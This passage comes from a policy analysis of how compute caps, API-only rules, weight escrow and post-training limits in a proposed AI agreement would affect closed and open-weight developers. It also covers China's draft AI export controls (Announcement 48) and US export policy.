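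But K3 hurt Moonshot's Chinese rivals too. In the two trading days after its release, Zhipu's shares lost about 42 per cent and MiniMax's about 25 per cent. *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have all been cutting prices. A rule that reduced price competition would therefore help some open-weight developers as well as the closed laboratories.

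An API-only rule would also leave much of that competition in place. It would remove the free copy of K3, but Moonshot could still sell access at any price it liked. Moonshot already charges about as much for K3 as Anthropic does for its Sonnet models. The rule would end competition from hosts who run K3 without Moonshot's agreement, and Moonshot could then raise its price too.

Closed laboratories could take over only a small amount of sales compared with what they already have. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot had a combined revenue run rate of about $3.4 billion in August. If all their customers moved to Anthropic or OpenAI and spent the same amount, those two companies' combined revenue would rise by about 2.5 per cent. This estimate excludes everyone who runs a free copy, and people who had to switch might pay more. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI reached their present revenues while free models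 a few months behind were available, so most of their customers apparently don't consider those models good enough substitutes.

The cap matters more over a longer period. Closed laboratories now stay ahead of free models by training better ones. If a cap stopped all training at that scale but left existing models unrestricted, K3 would remain free permanently and closed laboratories could no longer extend their lead by training better models. That would hurt companies that charge a premium for the newest model. Adding an API-only rule would largely solve this problem for them, because the best free model would then be the best that anyone could train below the cap.

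How long the rescue lasts depends on how quickly training methods improve. At the threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues cite, the time before someone could match a closed model trained with C operations by training a new one just under the cap is:

years ≈ ln(C ÷ cap) ÷ ln 3

With a cap of 10^24, that gives 5.7 years for Grok 4 and about a year and a half for Openshaw's model. On these figures, the largest closed models would be protected from free competition for much longer than the open-weight models that the rule would withdraw.

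The 5.7-year estimate is probably too long, since Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with far less compute. Starting from Kimi K2.5's compute, the formula gives 1.6 years. Developers can gain a lot from post-training and from training on the outputs of larger models, which Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing with Claude. But if the research limits in Scher and colleagues' draft worked, the gap between closed models and free ones would last longer.

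Existing models could also still improve somewhat. Zhipu says GLM-5.3's completion rate on coding tasks is more than 50 per cent higher than GLM-5.2's, mainly because of more post-training, with the same architecture and number of parameters. Under an API-only rule, outsiders could no longer post-train a published over-cap model on their own chips.

### How much income would each type of firm lose?

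Suppose that four companies each earn $100 million a year and that all their models are over the cap. Everyone obeys the rule, including hosts who already have a copy. Each company's loss is then:

loss = I + (1 − a)H + rA − min(S, mI + D)

- **I** is income from models installed on customers' machines, and **m** is the share of it that would move to the company's API.
- **H** is income from other hosts, and **a** is the share of it that comes from hosts who win approval.
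- **A** is income from the company's own API, subscriptions and apps, and **r** is the share of it that depends on the fame of its free models.
- **D** is what people who now run free copies would pay for the company's API.
- **S** is how much more the company could sell with its spare chips.

The last term is the income the company recovers through its API. Without spare chips, the company recovers nothing, no matter how many customers want to switch.

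Let m and a be one half. For the open-weight companies, r is 10 per cent and D is $10 million, while both are zero for the closed laboratory. These values and the income mixes are guesses, except that the API seller's mix is close to Zhipu's.

| Company | A | H | I | Loss with ample spare chips | Loss with no spare chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| API seller, like Zhipu | 86 | 0 | 14 | 6% | 23% |
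| Licensor, as Moonshot hopes to be | 80 | 20 | 0 | 8% | 18% |
| Installer, perhaps like Mistral | 30 | 0 | 70 | 28% | 73% |

The API seller would lose about four times as much without spare chips as with them. The installer would take a heavy loss even with spare chips and would be in serious trouble without them.

The API seller's result depends heavily on r, the share of its API income that comes from fame. If that share were 30 per cent, the seller would lose 23 per cent with ample chips and 40 per cent with none. If the share were zero and the seller had ample chips, it would gain about 3 per cent.

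There is little evidence about the size of r. Zhipu's API revenue rose sharply after it began publishing its best models, but its models were also improving and the whole market was growing. MiniMax's open platform and enterprise revenue grew eightfold over the same year. A cap might make r smaller, because developers would have no new over-cap models to make famous. They could also keep publishing models below the cap, which would keep customers aware of them.

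### Would it end their business?

Several Chinese companies already sell models that nobody can download. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen3-Max only through its API. Cheung and Wang describe Chinese press reports from January 2026 of a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to release all the weights and managers who cared more about API revenue.

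Alibaba has since partly returned to open weights. In July it announced that it would publish Qwen3.8, which would be its first open-weight model for a while, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*. Reuters' sources say that Alibaba, like Moonshot, wants a share of the revenue from the new model's major users. Its managers seem to treat publishing as a sales decision they can change from one model to the next. An API-only rule would remove that choice but would be unlikely to put Alibaba out of business.

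Start-ups have less to fall back on than ByteDance and Alibaba, which have large businesses outside AI and customers they can sell models to. Bloomberg analysts cited in 联合早报's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026) think Zhipu and MiniMax lack the resources to compete with the two companies. Zhipu tried keeping its flagship model closed in 2024 and decided it would do better by publishing weights. It is now in a stronger position, with more than 7.4 million registered users on its platform, but it still loses money.

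The cap would probably affect the start-ups' survival more than the API-only rule would. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development and had an adjusted loss of 1.96 billion yuan. MiniMax spent $297 million and had an adjusted loss of $293 million. A cap would cut some of this spending, which might bring both companies closer to a profit. But they fund it largely with investors' money, and those investors are presumably counting on better models. If the investors left, the companies would have to depend on their API sales, whether or not they could publish their weights.

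The claim that the rule "ends the business" is closer to true for non-profit publishers. A grant-funded university or research institute may have no paid API, so it would lose no sales, but people could no longer download and study its model, which is usually why it made one. Some of these models are large enough to be affected. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre published Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

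Such an institute could give the model to an approved host and ask for free access for researchers. The researchers could then query the model, but they could examine or change its weights only on the host's servers. Or the institute could publish only models below the cap, which are the ones most university groups can afford to train.

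## What would an escrow rule cost, and can it reach published weights?

Closed laboratories would keep almost all their income under an API-only rule or under escrow with continued use, although the escrow rule would require them to pay for tighter security and let outsiders supervise their servers. Sealed escrow would end their income from every model over the cap. Neither kind of escrow can bring back weights that a developer has already published.

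### Escrow with continued use

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a model that allied states would train together. Users could query the model through one central API, or the allies could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would offer its own API. Local copies would give faster answers, but the weights could also leak from each additional site.

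The custodian would have to watch every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests keeping the weights in a few data centres, with security that another state can check and that protects even against insiders. Defences that could stop the most capable states could take many years to build. If the drafters required that standard from the start, the model would have to stay off until its hosts met it. If they accepted a lower standard, a large laboratory could easily afford the guards and inspectors, but its weights would be at greater risk of theft.

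Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a technical form of custody that they call model locking. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only authorised chips could decrypt and run them. The developer could keep the encrypted weights while an oversight body held the key. Model locking would suit future models better than existing ones, because developers have already had readable copies of their over-cap models for months or years.

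An open-weight developer would also have to pay for supervision of its official servers, even though anyone could run the same published model elsewhere. That supervision would give almost no control over how the model is used, so drafters might reasonably exempt published models from this kind of escrow.

Continued use also makes a long agreement easier to accept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could put resources in escrow to show other countries that it would not misuse powerful AI. It suggests that indefinite escrow would be more acceptable if the United States could still use the resources for legitimate purposes. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that can keep selling access to its model.

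### Sealed escrow

Under sealed escrow, a company's immediate loss is:

lost income = revenue × share earned by over-cap models

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Zhipu's August run rate works out to about $0.4 billion a quarter. One assumption behind the table is that sealed escrow would also stop Zhipu's official API.

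| Cap (FLOP) | Share of Anthropic's revenue from over-cap models | Anthropic's loss per quarter | Zhipu's loss per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | About 100% | $16.8 billion | $0.4 billion, or all its revenue |
| 10^26 | Unknown; 25% to 75% assumed | $4.2 billion to $12.6 billion | Probably none |
| 10^27 | Perhaps none | Perhaps none | Probably none |

The share at 10^26 is a guess because nobody outside Anthropic knows the training compute of its 2026 models. The formula also ignores customers who would switch to Anthropic's smaller models. If models over the cap earned 75 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and half of that revenue moved to its smaller models, the loss would be $6.3 billion instead of $12.6 billion. At 10^24, Anthropic would have almost no models under the cap for customers to switch to.

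On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and warns that companies with Fable 5 built into their software could face interruptions.

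The order resembled sealed escrow under a high cap, which would stop the top models and leave the rest running. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 per cent between the second and third quarters. Growth had slowed, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames stronger competition and weaker models. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the episode is poor evidence about a seal lasting years.

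A low cap would be far more dangerous for Anthropic. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers paying for what they used. This income would stop as soon as the models stopped running.

Anthropic would still have to pay many of its bills, since Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that many of its computing contracts require payment regardless of usage. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi puts the company's cloud commitments at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough for two to three years of such payments. It could try to renegotiate or rent out the capacity, but other laboratories would be doing the same,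 so rental prices would probably fall.

A model could easily stay sealed after the money runs out. Scher and colleagues say a halt might need to last decades, and their possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says it is still unclear which conditions should lead states to relax such limits. A fixed release date would be simpler, but *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a state could wait until it got its resources back and then do what the escrow had discouraged. If a new model below the cap had caught up in the meantime, the sealed model might be worth very little when its developer got it back.

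It would also be hard to prove that a seal was complete. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Training creates many copies of the weights on different chips, and developers save intermediate versions. Even an honest laboratory might be unable to convince a rival state that it had handed over every copy.

If Anthropic kept a hidden copy of a sealed model, it could not sell the model to customers without inspectors noticing, though it could perhaps use the copy secretly for research. Sealed escrow would therefore reliably remove the income from a closed model, but it would give much weaker assurance that nobody was running it.

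### Weights that are already public

Graham Webster of Stanford University argues in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing an open-weight model after its release would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. The developer might still take it down from its main download site to comply formally. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

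If a developer had shared its weights with only a few customers, the authorities could try to recover every copy, but they could not easily verify that nobody had made another. After thousands of anonymous downloads, they would not know who had copies.

Escrow can therefore give a custodian exclusive control only over unpublished models, including those of companies that usually release their weights. When Moonshot was offering K3 only through its API, for example, a custodian could have taken charge of the model much as it could have taken charge of Claude. That was no longer possible eleven days later, when the weights had been published.

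Drafters could respond in two ways, with very different effects on developers. The first is to exempt published models from sealed escrow, because sealing them would achieve little. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Anthropic and OpenAI would then lose their main products while Moonshot and Zhipu could go on selling theirs, which is the reverse of the common claim. The Chinese companies would gain a huge new market, although they would need far more computing capacity to serve it.

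Alternatively, the drafters could ban companies from selling access to published over-cap models. This would treat the companies more equally, because Moonshot and Zhipu would lose their API income too, but people with private copies and enough hardware could still run the models.

### The limit on post-training

Governments cannot feasibly stop people from using released weights, but Scher and colleagues argue in their notes on Article IV that governments can prevent large modifications, because these need many chips for a long time. Their draft therefore has the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the draft is the only one with a strict limit on post-training.

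The limit is far above what an ordinary customer needs. Suppose a company fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. The formula for training compute gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^8 ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/4,500 of the limit. The table compares this with larger runs, using the draft's estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and assuming a rent of $3 per chip-hour. Real fine-tuning is usually less efficient, and preparing the data often costs much more than the computing.

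| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on 100 million tokens | 2.2 × 10^19 | 23 minutes | $20 |
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on 10 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.6 days | $1,900 |
| A run that needs inspectors' approval | Above 10^22 | More than 7.3 days | More than $8,400 |
| The largest permitted post-training run | 10^23 | 73 days | $84,000 |
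| Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1, if post-training accounts for the difference | 7 × 10^23 | 17 months | $590,000 |

The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, so a fine-tuning run above 10^22 FLOP would need the inspectors' approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. Most businesses and university groups that adapt a model would stay far below that limit. It would mainly affect developers that spend heavily on improving a finished model, both open-weight developers like DeepSeek and Zhipu and closed laboratories.

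The limit is less effective at restricting dangerous changes, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute. A developer might also try to split a large modification into several runs, each just below 10^23 FLOP, unless the final text required them to be counted together.

Enforcement would be difficult too. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the limit in 73 days. Insufficient memory would prevent some attempts, because full post-training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store each weight and the extra values used in training. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 10,700 gigabytes (GB), more than eight times the memory of 16 H100s. A 70-billion-parameter model such as Apertus would need about 1,120 GB and would just fit. But people can adapt larger models with much less memory by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

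### Reaching published models through hardware

The draft would also indirectly restrict the private use of very large models. It would require clusters to be in monitored sites if they exceed either the computing capacity of 16 H100s or those chips' combined 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips.

The memory limit is also meant to make it harder to train a model across many small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warned that a limit on computing capacity alone would let people do this with chips that have a lot of memory but less processing power, putting a large piece of the model on each cluster. The paper recommended a threshold of 1,280 GB, and the draft's definition now includes one.

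The same threshold determines which published models people can run on an unmonitored cluster. The memory needed for the weights is:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

All the parameters count toward the memory needed, including those that a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use for a particular token, because it may use them for the next one. Users can save memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy.

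| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Fits within 1,280 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 336 GB | Yes |
| A 2-trillion-parameter model | 2 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | Only at 4 bits, and barely |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | No |

The 2-trillion-parameter model barely fits at 4 bits. It would leave only 280 GB of memory for the text the chips are processing, which limits how many users the cluster can serve and how long their conversations can be. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, far more than a typical unmonitored cluster would have.

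Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very probably run on an unmonitored cluster, because even the best models are small compared with the hardware used to train them. DeepSeek-V3 could run on such a cluster, but K3 could not at these settings. The limit would become less useful if developers fitted the same abilities into smaller models. Users could also compress K3 further or keep part of it in ordinary computer memory, which the draft's limit does not count, though the answers would be worse or slower.

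Running DeepSeek-V3 properly takes 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars, so those who could run it outside monitored sites would mostly be companies, universities and governments. Households could still run smaller models.

Under the draft, a host could legally and openly serve K3 at a monitored site as long as it didn't train the model beyond the limit. To enforce sealed escrow on published models, inspectors would have to check that the site ran only approved models, as they would under an API-only rule. Barnett includes this check among the ways to control dangerous models. The check could shut down the large commercial hosts, which need many more than 16 chips, and leave small private clusters running.

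### Publishing before the cut-off date

An escrow rule that covers only unpublished models gives developers a reason to publish early. Let p be the probability that the rule takes effect. If it does, a company that has published gains G, the value of whatever business it can continue. If it does not, the company loses C by having given its model away. Publishing early pays if:

p × G > (1 − p) × C

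For a closed laboratory, C is very large, because publication would give its best model to every competitor. If C were 20 times G, publishing would be worthwhile only if the laboratory thought the rule was more than 95 per cent likely to take effect. For a company like Moonshot that plans to publish within days anyway, C is close to zero, so even a small chance of an agreement is a reason to publish sooner.

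As the cut-off date approaches and the agreement looks certain, even closed laboratories have more incentive to publish weights early. Concern about misuse or fear of lawsuits might still stop them. A government might also want early publication, for example to keep a model available to domestic users whatever happens to the company that made it.

Users have a similar incentive to download models early. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that organisations needing a fallback keep lawfully obtained weights and the hardware to run them, instead of relying on a download site. If many organisations did this, a custodian would have even less chance of controlling the model later.

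Drafters could set an earlier cutoff for deciding which models count as published. Suppose an agreement took effect on 1 January 2028 but treated every model released after 1 July 2027 as unpublished. A company that released its model in September 2027 would have to stop selling access to it in January, which would remove most of the commercial reason to publish. But copies downloaded before January would still work, so a government or employee who wanted the model to remain available would still have a reason to release it.

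The early date also has to come before developers expect it. If negotiators announced in May that they were considering July, companies could publish in June. Negotiators could prevent this by choosing a date already in the past, but that would penalise companies that had published legally and still not recover the weights. Transpacifica discusses a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on advanced models that might apply only to future ones. Such limits would give companies a reason to publish before they took effect.

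### Who would bear the burden?

The table assumes that developers obey the rules and that some people keep private copies of published models.

| Case | Closed laboratory | Open-weight developer | People with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow with continued use | Keeps its income but pays for security and risks losing its secrets | Keeps its API income but pays for supervision, probably from a smaller revenue | Can continue |
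| Sealed escrow at 10^24, with published models exempt | Loses almost all its income | Keeps its business and may gain customers | Can continue |
| Sealed escrow at 10^24, with a ban on selling access to published models | Loses almost all its income | Loses almost all its income | Can continue on small private clusters |
| Sealed escrow at 10^26 | Loses its income from the largest models, though some customers switch to smaller ones | Probably loses nothing | Can continue |
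| Post-training limit of 10^23 | Cannot make large improvements to existing models | Cannot make large improvements to existing models | Can do ordinary fine-tuning |
| Sealed escrow for a model published after an early cut-off date | Loses its secret and its income from the model | Loses its official income from the model | Can continue on small private clusters |

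## How would the rules fall on countries whose firms publish weights?

A government may value open-weight models even when their developers earn little from them, because the models can help its chipmakers, its diplomats or its army. It may also decide that some models are too valuable or too dangerous to give away. Chinese officials have recently praised open models in public while drafting export controls on the most advanced ones. The United States and the European Union each have policies with competing aims too.

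### What China gains from publication

Publishing weights makes up for some of China's shortage of chips, since foreign users run the models on their own hardware. In *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) argues that this moves the computing costs to the countries that adopt the models. Engineers there also test and adapt the models, which amounts to free research for the developers.

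Chinese chipmakers benefit from a published model because they can all optimise for it. Much of Nvidia's lead comes from CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Cheung and Wang quote Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying that Chinese products are "rapidly dismantling" this advantage, though factories still can't make enough Chinese chips. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reports that the state-owned company China Telecom used 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors to train an open-weight model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. This shows that Huawei's chips can train a medium-sized model, but it doesn't show how good the model is.

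Open models also bring China influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, with access to models in place of loans. They cite a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that take the models to accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms as well.

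President Xi Jinping told the same conference that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned of "new historical injustices". Zweifel-Keegan reads the speech as part of a Chinese effort to present open models as a global public good. But neither remark commits China to publishing its best models, and a government could cooperate with developing countries by offering them cheap API access instead.

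The last benefit is to the Chinese state as a user. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline and fine-tune it on classified data. Nobody outside can see the data or switch the model off. Cheung and Wang treat this as a reason for publication, but the state could get the same benefit by asking Moonshot or Alibaba for a private copy of the weights, as it presumably could with ByteDance's closed models.

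An API-only rule would therefore damage some of these benefits more than others. China would lose the free research and much of the influence that comes from letting anyone download a model. Chipmakers could keep most of their benefit if the rule let them work with the weights as approved hosts. The state could also keep using models offline under such an exception, but foreign inspectors would want to know what was running on its servers. The Chinese government might refuse those inspections even if it were willing to restrict downloads.

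### Tiered governance

Chinese legal scholars have proposed "tiered governance", with different rules for models at different capability levels. The most detailed version that Cheung and Wang describe comes from Chen Bing of Nankai University, who presented it in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork before publishing it. Frontier technology would go through a security assessment and export controls. Technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed or be opened only to a limited group.

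Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the publication of particular dangerous models, including any whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Her ban would apply to models of any size, and a large model with neither capability could remain open. This would track danger more closely than a compute cap does, but someone would have to test each model before release.

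A senior engineer at Zhipu argued to Cheung and Wang for leaving things as they are. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This argument is decent while Chinese models trail American ones, but if one of them took the lead in something like cyberattacks, publishing it would give the United States a capability it did not already have.

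By early July, China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at the meetings suggested treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, the discussions covered possible restrictions on foreign access, including to unreleased models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the ministry was also consulting chip companies.

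Moonshot still uploaded the weights of K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. That same week, the state broadcaster CCTV used a commentary account it runs to explain the logic of tiered governance to a general audience.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports. Companies may not export anything on the catalogue's prohibited list, and items on its restricted list are subject to review, according to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translated the previous edition. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

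Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide for companies, counts six prohibited and seventeen restricted AI technologies. Three of the tests matter most for developers of large models:

- If a developer trained the model on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, it could not export the model at all.
- If it used "important data", it would need a licence, with some exceptions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes this category as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.
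- Whatever the data, it would need a licence to export the model's core technology if training took at least 10^26 FLOP, if the model has at least two trillion parameters, or if the model is among the world's leaders.

Accounts differ on how these tests combine. Bloomberg describes a single test under which a model must contain important data and either have two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate ground for control, and compute, size and ranking as alternatives to one another. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, examined the draft closely and also treats those three thresholds as alternatives. These two readings are probably right, because they are more detailed than Bloomberg's and agree with each other.

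If Moonshot trained a three-trillion-parameter successor to K3 only on public web pages, it could export the model freely on Bloomberg's reading, but on the other reading the number of parameters alone would subject the model to export controls.

The exceptions for important data also apply only to that test. A developer could avoid the test if all the important data was lawfully public, or if it kept the share of important data to 0.1 per cent or less, took safety measures, and ensured that the model neither reproduced the data nor substantially improved research on core technology in that field. If officials measured the share in tokens, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could include up to 15 billion tokens of important data. The model would still need a licence if it had more than two trillion parameters.

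The compute threshold currently covers no Chinese model with a public estimate. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in October. The size threshold covers four models: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. One of the Alibaba models, a mixture of experts, is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by the usual naming convention means that 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters are active. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Alibaba would have to train it on this many tokens:

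10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14

That is 175 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A Chinese regulator who relied on compute alone would miss all the largest Chinese models. A developer could avoid a size threshold by stopping just short of two trillion parameters. But Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion, and ChinaTalk expects the next releases from several other developers to pass the threshold.

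The ranking test is the vaguest. A model would count as leading if it were in the global top ten on overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or possibly some other measure. A small, cheap model could therefore come under control just because many people use it. The draft also does not name a ranking body, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

### Is the Chinese draft an API-only rule?

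China's proposed export controls on AI technology resemble a restricted-use rule in some ways. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the Commerce Ministry's answers to journalists, which explain how the ministry would treat each way of supplying a restricted model abroad. The table compares that treatment with a simple API-only rule for models over the cap.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Chinese draft | API-only rule |
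|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | No export licence | Allowed on approved servers |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export licence, which can be automatic | Allowed if the servers are approved |
| A foreign customer's or host's servers | Ordinary export licence | Allowed only for approved hosts |
| A light version on the user's own device | No export licence | Forbidden if it counts as the same model |
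| New publication of the weights | Automatic export licence | Forbidden |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls | Official downloads end, but private copies remain |

The largest difference is over publication. The ministry said it wanted to encourage open source and that developers publishing AI technology would get a licence almost as soon as they applied. An API-only rule would bar those developers from publishing their models' weights.

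The combination would have had odd results for K3. Had the draft been in force in July, Moonshot could have sold API access abroad from 16 July without an export licence. It would then have needed an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse, to give the weights to one American cloud company, but only an automatic licence to publish them for everyone, including that company. An API-only rule would do almost the reverse, forbidding publication but potentially letting the American company serve K3 as an approved host.

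Even after a developer publishes a model's weights, the draft would still cover intermediate checkpoints, source code and techniques for making training and use more efficient, which developers of open-weight models often keep private. Moonshot might therefore need a licence to help Microsoft or Amazon run K3 more efficiently, even though both companies can download the weights.

Even an automatic licence would be more than a formality, however. Developers would have to tell the ministry before they published, and officials could later make the licence harder to get. Thorbecke similarly argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that the government isn't closing off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also warn companies not to rely on the easier procedures until the final rules appear. An automatic licence would be of no use for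 a model on the prohibited list.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including those already under way. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists what they must register: transferring ownership abroad, licensing technology for use abroad, passing control of the technology to a foreign owner, and anything else the ministry specifies. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be a reference to publishing weights. Registration lets officials see what is leaving the country but doesn't require companies to get their permission.

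The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have followed, so the controls remain a proposal and the registration duty presumably continues. China Telecom's model came to public attention two weeks after the consultation closed, with its weights available for download. At 285 billion parameters, it is far below the size threshold, so its publication is weak evidence of how officials would treat a much larger model.

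The reasons for the draft are also mixed. The Ministry of Commerce says it wants to keep AI under human control and stop criminals from obtaining tools that write malicious code. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on the most advanced models have more to do with protecting intellectual property, and notes that China has used the catalogue to gain leverage from other technologies it dominates. 香港01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, openly welcomes the controls as a way to protect national assets and gain bargaining power against the United States.

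The ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. If officials can give some countries quicker access, they can use it as a reward for joining. A treaty that restricted every over-cap model would remove that option.

### The United States

The United States has the leading closed laboratories, but also open-weight developers such as Nvidia and Meta, though Meta has become more cautious about publishing weights. OpenAI is in both groups because it released the open-weight gpt-oss. Reflection AI, a start-up, raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open-weight models that could compete with China's. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged such models, partly because they could become a global standard.

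Earlier American controls applied to closed models instead. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it was about chips, but it also required an export licence for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The department exempted published weights, in line with the general principle that American export controls don't cover published information. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one.

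This is nearly the opposite of the common claim. A company that kept its weights secret would have needed permission, or an exception for trusted countries, to put its best model on a server abroad, while Meta could have published an equally large model without permission. The rule was based on the idea that secrecy is worth protecting only while it exists, so each more powerful open release would have narrowed the range of closed models that needed a licence.

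The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and has not replaced it. Chinese officials had nevertheless studied it. 赛迪智库 published a Chinese translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), within days of the withdrawal, hoping government departments would find it useful. The framework's 10^26 FLOP threshold reappeared in Announcement 48, though the figure predates the framework and also appears in Californian law.

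Cheung and Wang conclude that the United States has no legal way to control model weights. That is too broad if they mean to include closed models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two best models, as the section on escrow described. By 6 July it had revoked the order, according to a headline in 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen. Officials could cut off access so quickly because Anthropic had kept control of the weights.

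The order may even have made open models, which can't leave their users in the same position, look safer to foreign buyers. Zweifel-Keegan reports that American technology executives told Politico the order had unnerved them and might undermine the government's programme for selling American AI abroad.

Since the summer, the American debate has mostly been about Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House prefers banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them. The stated concern is national security, although The Decoder notes that K3 is far behind the best Western models on cybersecurity tests. Some in Washington have also discussed country-of-origin labels for models.

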